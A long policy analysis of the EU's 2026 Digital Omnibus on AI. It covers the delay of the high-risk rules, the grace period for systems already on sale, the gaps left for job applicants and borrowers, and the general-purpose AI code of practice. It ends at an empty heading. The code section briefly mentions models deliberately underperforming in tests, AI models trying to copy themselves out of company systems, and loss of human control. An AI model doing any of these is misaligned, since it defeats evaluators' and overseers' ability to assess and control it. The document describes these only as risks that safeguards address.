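Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the law on 29 June, according to the text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied.

The Commission could have avoided this race by proposing a separate amendment to Article 113, which contains the AI Act's dates. Caroli argued that it should have done so, and that Parliament and the Council could have passed the amendment in as little as a couple of months. The Commission instead put the postponement in a package with disputed changes to data protection, staff training and registration. If the legislators had failed to agree on the package by 2 August, companies would have faced the original rules for a few months before the new dates replaced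 them. Combining the measures probably made the disputed changes harder to keep opposing, since a long fight over any of them put the postponement at risk.

### What the final law changed

The European Parliament and Council explain their reasons in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs of a law, which help to interpret it but impose no duties. In recital 2, they attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and the late creation of supervision and conformity assessment systems in the member states. In recital 40, they add the delayed availability of common specifications and "alternative guidance", and conclude that keeping the 2 August 2026 date would have put the effective application of the rules at risk and could have raised costs significantly.

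Recital 40 lists two things that companies were waiting for from the Commission, not from CEN and CENELEC. The member states, whose governments voted for the postponement in the Council, were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The amended Article 113 sets new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the Official Journal text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, Section 2 contains the essential requirements, and Section 3 sets out the duties of providers and of the organisations that use their systems. Annex III providers got 16 more months and Annex I manufacturers got 12. The rest of the AI Act mostly kept its timetable, although providers of generative AI already on the market got four more months to mark its output.

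Recital 40 takes the place of the conditional decision and says that the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are ready "in due time". It sets no deadline for the standards and no consequence if they are late again. The articles give dates for some guidance. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how the AI Act fits with the product laws in Section A of Annex I. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply.

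Article 40 now requires the Commission to ask the European standards organisations, "without undue delay", for standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and an Annex I product law together. For instance, a company that sells software for reading X-rays has to satisfy both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. With a joint standard, it could run one set of tests and keep one set of documents for the requirements that overlap.

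Joint standards are a good idea but will probably come too late for August 2028. Even if they meet the Commission's four-year target, they would not be ready until about 2030. The work may also compete for the same scarce experts. The law provides quicker relief on one subject by treating some systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

On 12 March 2026, several business organisations asked for AI requirements to go into the laws that already governed their products. The legislators agreed to this for machinery and moved it from Section A to Section B of Annex I. A manufacturer of factory robots with an AI system that stops the arm when a worker comes too close will therefore follow the Machinery Regulation, and most of the AI Act will no longer apply to it directly.

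The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and under recital 42 these should apply by 2 August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap". There could still be a gap if the Commission is late, because a manufacturer under Section A will have to meet the AI Act's requirements from that date regardless, while the robot manufacturer will have no corresponding duties until the Commission has written them.

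The late AI standards will still matter to robot manufacturers after the move. Until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council allow manufacturers to gain a presumption of conformity by using the standards JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act.

Manufacturers under the other laws in Section A got a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify which AI Act requirements those laws already cover with equivalent or better protection, and it may limit those requirements.

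### The grace period for systems already on sale

The postponement has a lasting effect because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given "type and model" went on sale. If that sale was lawful and came before the cut-off, the company can keep selling further units without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

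Suppose a company sells a new hiring tool to a single employer on 15 November 2027, before the Annex III rules start to apply on 2 December. The company then sells the same tool, unchanged, to 500 more employers between 2028 and 2035. Under the AI Act, it can make all of those sales without a conformity assessment, a quality management system or proof that it tested its data for bias. Other laws, including those on discrimination, still apply to the tool.

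A competitor that launches a similar product on 10 December 2027 must meet every requirement from the start. The two products could be on the market together for years, and the one subject to fewer checks would be cheaper to supply.

Under the original timetable, the first company would have been in the same position as its competitor, because the rules would already have applied for 15 months when it launched. The postponement also moved the cut-off for the grace period. It therefore exempts most new high-risk systems that companies launch in the extra 16 months, and the exemption can continue after the delay ends.

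The exemption can end in two ways. If the company significantly changes the tool's design in 2029, for example by adding a feature that scores video interviews, it must comply in full and carry out a conformity assessment. If public authorities are among the intended users, the provider and those authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. The 2030 deadline does not apply to an exempt tool sold only to private employers.

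The rule suits physical products better than software. A manufacturer can make the same lift for a decade, but a software company may update its product every week and retrain its model every few months. Recital 39 does not specify how many small updates add up to a significant change. A cautious company might put off a major improvement, even one that would make the product fairer, because the change could bring the product under the full rules.

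### The arguments over the delay

The case for postponing rests partly on cost. The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Niestadt gives a slightly different total of up to €429.5 million a year. Of this, €68 million to €204 million came from the new timetable and €222.75 million from removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. The legislators kept a weaker version of that duty, so companies may save less than the Commission expected.

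The estimated saving from the postponement is very uncertain, as its upper end is three times its lower end. Its range spans €136 million, the same as the range of the Commission's total, so the postponement seems to account for all the uncertainty in that total. The postponement can also save money only while it lasts, since most companies will still have to comply eventually.

The better economic argument for the postponement is that it avoids duplicated work. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have needed its own method for checking whether its data were representative. If the standard then prescribed a different method, the company would have had to repeat the work or defend its own method to inspectors. Large firms can afford that more easily than small ones. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also found the extension reasonable.

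Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI systems to assess credit, welcomed the delay. Companies still found the wider effort to cut regulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the formal study that normally accompanies a major proposal. It described its amendments as technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This claim was hard to defend even then, and within four months the Council and the parliamentary committees had chosen another option. The Commission could have used an assessment to compare fixed and conditional dates and to examine how many systems the grace period would exempt.

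The European Commission also expected no change in the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change which systems the law covered or what it required of them. That reasoning overlooks when the requirements apply. A requirement that starts to apply in December 2027 does not help a job applicant whom an unfair tool rejects early that year, and the grace period can exempt the same tool long after December.

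The EU's data protection bodies were less hostile than the campaign groups. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, published Joint Opinion 1/2026 in January 2026. They supported the aim of fixing problems with the AI Act's implementation. Their main objections, in Niestadt's summary, concerned other parts of the proposal:

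- They wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect bias.
- They opposed ending the registration of systems that work in a high-risk area but that the provider considers not to be high-risk.
- They opposed removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI.
- They wanted data protection authorities to take part in the new EU-level "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which companies test AI systems under supervision.

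The legislators accepted much of this. The final law allows the use of sensitive data only where "strictly necessary", keeps registration in a shorter form and requires companies to support staff training, though not to guarantee any level of knowledge. It also requires the Commission to set rules for involving data protection authorities in sandboxes. The critics of the omnibus therefore influenced its other parts, but the delay passed at its maximum length.

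Campaign groups objected to the delay itself. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about it, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the wider omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* presents a joint analysis that several European organisations published after the law passed. The organisations argued that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on the standards, instead of reopening it before some of its main safeguards had started to apply.

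This criticism is fair of the Commission's own guidance. It is less convincing on the standards, because by November 2025 no amount of support could have produced a full set in time for August 2026. Common specifications were still possible, but writing them for the hardest subjects would have raised the same disputes that had slowed JTC 21.

Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks the delay solved little, but she starts from the opposite position. She considers the AI Act too demanding and would have liked more help for innovation. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argued that the law provided more time but left the real difficulties in place, because they lie in the Act's design. The standards have to serve sectors as different as healthcare, education and policing, so a text that works in one may mean little in another. Few notified bodies are qualified to assess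 a product under several laws at once. She wrote that a provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it when the new date arrives.

Raposo is right that postponing the deadline does not itself produce standards, but she somewhat understates the value of the rest of the law. Notified bodies can now submit a single application to work under both the AI Act and certain product laws. This might increase their number, although Raposo doubts that enough qualified ones will come forward. The duty to request joint standards responds to her complaint about sectors, though slowly. Six weeks after her article appeared, the Commission cited the first AI standard. The extra time will have been useful if the standards on data and bias follow by mid-2027; otherwise, Raposo will have been largely right.

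### Were the late standards the cause or the occasion?

There is good evidence that the lack of standards contributed to the postponement. None had legal effect on 2 August 2026, and both the proposal and the final law cite their absence as a reason. The Commission's original design also included a mechanism that could end the delay early, which would have been unnecessary if the Commission had only wanted a long delay. The length of the delay was plausible too. CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the standards available by the end of 2026, and adding six months for companies to prepare gives a start in mid-2027. The latest date for Annex III was about five months after that.

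The missing standards did not make a postponement legally necessary, because using standards is voluntary. Caroli considered the delays in the member states more serious, because a law can apply without standards but needs authorities to enforce it. Many participants in the public debate blamed only the standards bodies.

The postponement was also part of a political programme to simplify EU law and improve competitiveness, which the Commission had announced in February 2025. By October, national leaders were calling for further "ambitious" packages, including on digital rules. The digital omnibus was the seventh package. Several of its AI provisions, such as those on staff training and registration, had little to do with standards. A commentary on the European law site Jean-Monnet-Saar describes the method as combining a broad political story about reducing regulation with specific complaints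 from stakeholders.

In the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposal, the European Commission acknowledged that stakeholders had often asked more for clarity about how to apply the rules than for changes to them. Less than nine months before the high-risk requirements were due to apply, the Commission listed about a dozen sets of AI Act guidelines that it was still preparing, including those on the high-risk requirements.

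The late standards explain part of the delay, and probably most of the support for it, but not why the EU chose this remedy. If the standards had been ready on time, the Commission would have found it much harder to justify moving the date, although the missing national authorities might still have led to a shorter pause. The Commission might have relied on guidelines and a narrow amendment if there had been no simplification campaign. The legislators also chose fixed dates, which removed the formal link between the delay and the late standards. Even if JTC 21 finished every standard in early 2027, providers of hiring tools would not have to comply until December.

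## What governs high-risk AI until December 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants, and a bank starts using similar software to score loan applicants. Annex III lists both uses, but the high-risk rules do not start until December, and the grace period may exempt both systems even then. Both groups of applicants therefore depend on the parts of the AI Act that already apply and on more general laws. The European Commission says on its AI Act page that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough for the specific problems of AI.

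### The parts of the AI Act that already apply

The AI Act bans nine practices, and some of the bans affect hiring and lending. An employer may not use AI to infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices in a video interview. A lender that marked people down for behaviour unrelated to their finances could fall under the ban on social scoring. According to the law firm Reed Smith, formal enforcement of the bans began on 2 August 2026. An ordinary ranking tool or credit model involves none of the banned practices, so the bans do not apply to it, however inaccurate or biased it is.

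Companies must also help their staff learn about AI, and banks must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, as Clancy noted.

Another provision allows companies to test for bias but does not require it. To find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The European Union now lets developers use such data under strict conditions. For example, the developer must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Legislators allowed this early so that companies could prepare for the duty to look for bias in Article 10, which starts only in December 2027.

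A few duties concern high-risk systems but lie outside the three sections that the legislators postponed, so their legal status until December 2027 is unclear. One is Article 86, which lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply before December 2027, so Article 86 probably covers no systems until then. The grace period supports this reading, because it exempts companies from nearly the whole AI Act, not just from the postponed sections. A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 in 2027 would have an arguable but weak case. The same problem affects the duties to register high-risk systems and to report serious incidents.

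### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers the most help. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies may make them only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, and must usually let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. A borrower therefore already has something close to the right in Article 86.

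The job applicant is in a weaker position. If a recruiter looks at the ranking and makes a real decision, Article 22 does not apply. If the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, the case might fall under *SCHUFA*, but an applicant can seldom find out how recruiters behave. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not have this gap. In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, Finn (2026) reported that human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status.

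The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before a company evaluates people extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. The employer or lender that decides how to use the data must carry out this assessment. The tool's developer often has no such duty, although it knows far more about how the tool works.

### Equality law

EU law prohibits discrimination in recruitment on grounds of sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. This includes indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages one group without good reason. An employer therefore cannot defend a biased ranking by pointing out that the software had no data on the applicants' sex.

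A Finnish case shows that equality law can apply to automated scoring. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal examined a lender that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The lender's model scored people by their sex, age, first language and place of residence, and did not consider the man's income or payment history. The tribunal found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order.

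That case was unusually easy to prove because the model used sex and language directly. A modern hiring tool may combine hundreds of details from an application, and a rejected applicant cannot see how it treated other applicants. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence against the employer. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. Those facts are hard to establish without the test results and logs that the AI Act will eventually require.

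Borrowers have narrower rights under the main equality directives, because outside employment these cover only race and sex. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, partly fills this gap by prohibiting discrimination on more grounds in the consumer loans it covers.

### Supervision of lenders and product liability

Banks also have a supervisor that can examine their models before anyone complains. Under European Banking Authority lending guidelines that have applied since 2021, banks should check data quality in automated credit models, have procedures for preventing bias, and make the results traceable. The Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to human intervention when a lender assesses someone by automated means. It also bars lenders from using social network data for the assessment. No comparable authority regularly inspects employers' recruitment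 software. Labour inspectors and equality bodies have some powers, but these vary between countries, and officials often use them only after a complaint.

The new Product Liability Directive will help few applicants or borrowers. It applies to software and other products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves give a right to compensation. A patient could claim for an injury caused by faulty diagnostic software, but someone who lost a job because of a faulty ranking usually could not.

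The postponement also makes some of the remaining claims harder. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. Until the high-risk rules apply, a claimant cannot use a breach of Articles 9 to 15 to establish that presumption. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

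### What is missing in 2027

| Duty under the high-risk rules | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | GDPR impact assessment | A duty on the developer |
| Data quality and bias checks (Article 10) | GDPR accuracy principle, equality law | A duty to check training data before sale |
| Documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12) | GDPR records of data use | Records that show how the tool produced a particular result |
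| Human oversight (Article 14) | Human review of fully automated decisions | Controls built into the tool, whoever makes the final decision |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | GDPR security rules, banking guidelines | A declared level of accuracy |
| Registration (Article 49) | None | A public record that the tool is on sale |

Most of the existing rules apply to the employer or lender, and many help only after someone has suffered harm and complained. The high-risk rules would make the developer find problems before the first sale. This matters more for hiring than for credit, because banks already have to control their models.

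### Management standards as a substitute

Developers that want to prepare early and employers that want to choose a good tool need a technical benchmark, and two voluntary documents are obvious candidates. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation should manage its AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using the framework assigns responsibility for AI risks, describes each system and the people it affects, tests for the risks it has found, and decides what to do about them.

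Both documents cover most of the subjects in Articles 9 to 15 but largely let the company decide how good its system has to be.

| Subject | AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Reduce risks to health, safety and rights until the remainder is acceptable | Assess risks against the organisation's own criteria | Assess risks against the organisation's own tolerance |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Define data quality requirements and meet them | Evaluate and document bias |
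| Logging | Build automatic logging into the system | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Monitor the system in use |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can override or stop it | Define processes for responsible use | Define and document oversight processes |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and declare it | Define how to verify and validate the system | Test and document validity and reliability |

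The AI Act is also vague, since it does not define "appropriate" or "acceptable". But an authority or a court can overrule a company's reading of the Act, while under the two voluntary documents the company's own choice is normally final.

Private certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue certificates, which a customer could easily mistake for proof that a product is safe. Suppose a developer's policy is to test its ranking tool for bias every year and accept the result if women are shortlisted at 60 percent or more of the rate for men. The test gives 62 percent. The auditor can confirm that the developer has a policy, ran the test, recorded the result and had a manager review it. The developer can therefore keep its certificate while selling a tool that puts women at a serious disadvantage.

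A certificate may also cover only part of a company, and the company can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies doing so. Auditors examine a sample of records, usually once a year, while the developer may retrain its model every month. The certifier has some reason to be lenient because the developer pays it and can switch to another.

Certification is still useful because a company with a working management system is more likely to test its product at all, and an employer can ask to see the results. But for a particular hiring tool, the employer learns more from those results than from the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 also has no legal effect under the AI Act. EN 18286 does, but it too concerns the organisation more than the product.

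### Late guidelines and an unused power

Guidelines from the Commission could provide a standard to judge by, but these are late too. The Commission had to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, as the newsletter datalawgy pointed out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy. When the legislators postponed the rest of the section on classification, they did not postpone the Commission's duty to publish them.

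The delay matters because companies often do not know whether the high-risk rules will cover them. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, cites a study of more than 100 business AI systems that classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk but could not place 40 percent. That study was done before legislators agreed on the final AI Act. The developers and users the agency interviewed sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same system.

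Article 6(3) of the AI Act adds to the uncertainty. It lets a provider treat a system in an Annex III area as not high-risk if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warned that providers could use this exception to avoid the safeguards, because they decide for themselves whether it applies, and recommended reading it narrowly. The exception should not help the seller of a ranking tool, since a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Finn noted that, under the Commission's draft, a seller also could not avoid high-risk status by splitting the tool into several smaller systems that together influence the decision.

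The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The guidelines cover which systems count as high-risk, but the developer of the ranking tool can already see that recruitment software is on the list. The developer needs to know how representative its data must be and how to measure accuracy. The European Commission left those requirements to later guidelines, for which the amended AI Act sets no date.

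The Commission could also adopt common specifications if it is unlikely to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. That condition is easiest to argue for datasets, where the drafting was furthest behind. A data specification would also be the most useful to have early, because developers have to collect data long before they can test or sell a product. The Commission would face the same disagreements about fairness as JTC 21. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it weakens as December 2027 approaches.

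### Authorities and notified bodies

By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only 8 of the 27 states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

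As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority and six that had designated neither. The other twelve had drafted laws, announced plans or appointed only one authority. Italy had designated both, while Germany and France were still working on legislation. The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate a market surveillance authority.

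The missing authorities already weaken enforcement of the bans and make it harder to judge how much protection the postponement removed. If the rules for hiring tools had taken effect in August 2026, applicants in several countries might have had new rights but no authority to enforce them.

All 27 EU member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. The AI Act gives these bodies access to documents that companies keep under the Act. This power will be of little use against a tool that ranks applicants in 2027, because its developer will not yet have to keep most of those documents. The bodies can still use their powers under other laws. Applicants will get the most help from data protection law in 2027, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found in 2024 that some of the authorities that enforce it were struggling to carry out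 their existing duties with the resources they had.

A shortage of notified bodies would affect biometric systems and many Annex I products, but not the ranking tool or the credit model. A member state without a notifying authority cannot approve any notified bodies under the AI Act, but providers may use a notified body from another member state.

A 2026 change to EU law allows notified bodies that already assess Annex I products, such as medical devices, to check AI requirements under certain conditions before they have a separate AI Act designation. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes the permission as lasting 18 months from July 2026. On that reading, it would end about six months before the Annex I rules apply, so it would mainly help manufacturers that seek an early assessment.

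### Evidence on safety

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights provides the most direct evidence on how developers and users assess risks to people's rights. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six were with developers or users of AI, some of them both, and twelve were with independent experts.

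None of the developers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, though some also looked for bias. Many relied on human oversight to catch errors, even though people tend to trust a computer's output too readily. No one interviewed about employment mentioned the right to work or to choose an occupation.

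The sample was small, with only seven interviews on employment, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights presents the findings as a partial picture. Companies that agree to discuss their practices with a rights agency may also be more careful than average, in which case typical practice is worse than the findings suggest. The interviews took place before the Commission proposed the postponement, so they show the size of the risk but not the effect of the delay. The findings still weaken the idea that companies will fill the gap voluntarily.

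Tests of actual systems show that the risk goes beyond poor paperwork. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch bought job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. Facebook showed one for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, and one for childcare workers to 6,456 women and 258 men. Annex III covers software that targets job advertisements. The experiment measured who saw the advertisements, not who got the jobs or what effect the postponement would have. In February 2025, after a complaint from campaigners, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex. Existing equality law could therefore apply to the system, but the finding came more than four years after AlgorithmWatch's experiment and was not binding.

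Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested résumé screening more directly in 2024. They put names associated with different groups on more than 500 real résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11 percent. This was a laboratory test of models that are now old, and commercial products may add safeguards, so the percentages do not describe the tools on sale in 2027. But the study shows that a developer could build a biased ranking tool unintentionally and would need to test for bias.

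New York City offers a rough idea of what a binding rule might have achieved. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The study could not establish how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool and the law leaves employers much room to decide whether they do. The European rules are broader and carry higher fines, but a duty that depends on self-classification and weak enforcement could achieve less than expected in Europe too. The postponement therefore probably removes less protection than the list of missing duties suggests.

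Nobody seems to have measured whether companies slowed their preparations after the postponement. Clancy reports that banks welcomed the delay, but that doesn't show how they used the extra time. To detect a slowdown, a survey in 2027 would need comparable figures from before November 2025, because a company that had done little by 2027 might have done just as little under the original deadline. Many of the people the agency interviewed were already waiting for guidance when the rules were still due in August 2026.

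## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on time, even though no harmonised standard covered them. Providers such as OpenAI and Google have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, 28 months before the rules for hiring tools are due to apply. Legislators had planned for missing standards by including a voluntary code of practice in the law as a substitute.

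### Why the law provided a substitute

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Providers have further duties if their models carry "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

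CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists four extra duties for providers under Article 55: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not specify which tests a model must pass or what level of risk is too high.

Standards could not have supplied that detail by August 2025. European Parliament Research explains that the Commission's first request for standards did not cover general-purpose models because Parliament and the Council added the chapter on them to the AI Act later. The Act's final text appeared only about a year before the duties began.

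Article 53 lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available. The legislators wanted the code by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself, much as it can adopt common specifications for high-risk systems.

### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). One working group handled transparency and copyright, and three others shared the safety and security chapter, which lists nine authors. Matthias Samwald, neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired those three groups.

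The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, as the law firm Freshfields recorded in *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). They collected comments on each draft, and for the last round they used a survey and workshops, some of them for model providers, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The code was originally due in May, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). It came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. On 1 August, the day before they took effect, the Commission issued an opinion that the code was adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert.

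This delay did much less damage than the one in JTC 21. Companies had little time to read the final text, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The Commission also said in its *General FAQ* that the AI Office, which supervises these models, would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time to carry out all the measures.

### What the code is worth in law

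Providers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

Suppose the AI Office thinks a provider did too little to test whether its model could help with cyberattacks. If the provider had followed a cited standard on testing, the AI Office would have to show why the tests were still inadequate. If the provider had followed the code instead, it could point to that in its defence, but the AI Office would have no presumption to overcome and could reach its own view of what Article 55 requires.

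Signing brings benefits that resemble a weak presumption of conformity. The European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The AI Act supports this, since it requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when setting a fine. But the lighter supervision is a policy that the Commission could change without an amendment to the law.

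The original AI Act also let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure whose adoption involves a committee of member states. Approval would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. Legislators removed this power in 2026. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus on AI explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

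The amendment makes little difference to companies that have signed. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still assess whether a code is adequate, and providers can still rely on one that passes. But the amendment removed one way to give the code more legal weight, and it remains unclear what "general validity" would have meant for companies that refused to sign.

### What the safety chapter requires

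The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, and a company preparing a new frontier model would meet most of them in roughly this order.

The company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risk. It must state when the company will run quick tests during development, what level of risk the company will accept and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when a future model will reach the next level of risk. The company finalises the framework at least two weeks before release, gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days and reviews the framework at least once a year.

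**Identifying risks.** Four risks are compulsory for every provider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups of people or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democratic processes. It decides which of these its model poses, then writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

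To analyse a risk, the company tests the model, works out how harm could arise and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Testers have to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as a likely criminal could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

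Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if it cannot find qualified ones after an early search, which might include a public call lasting 20 business days. It can also do without them if the new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model released before the code was published can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the code's own assessment, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

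If the company decides the risk is acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Safeguards to reduce risk can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users at first. The company also has to protect the model from theft. Its defences should withstand attackers such as a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They should also protect against insiders, a term that includes AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is weaker than one anybody can already download.

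**Reporting.** By the day of release, the AI Office should receive a report with the test results and a detailed justification for going ahead. A company that acts in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report every six months. It must also report serious incidents within a fixed period after learning that its model was involved:

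| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

**Assigning responsibility.** The company has to name who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors that work and who checks it independently. It can satisfy this measure by giving the monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The company must also give these people enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

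The European Commission expected companies to find parts of the code hard to interpret. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the commitment about responsibilities, with a legal analysis and a checklist. The report identifies the measure defining the four roles as most in need of clarification. This measure is already one of the more detailed in the chapter, so the less detailed ones may need similar explanations.

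### How one measure leaves the threshold to the company

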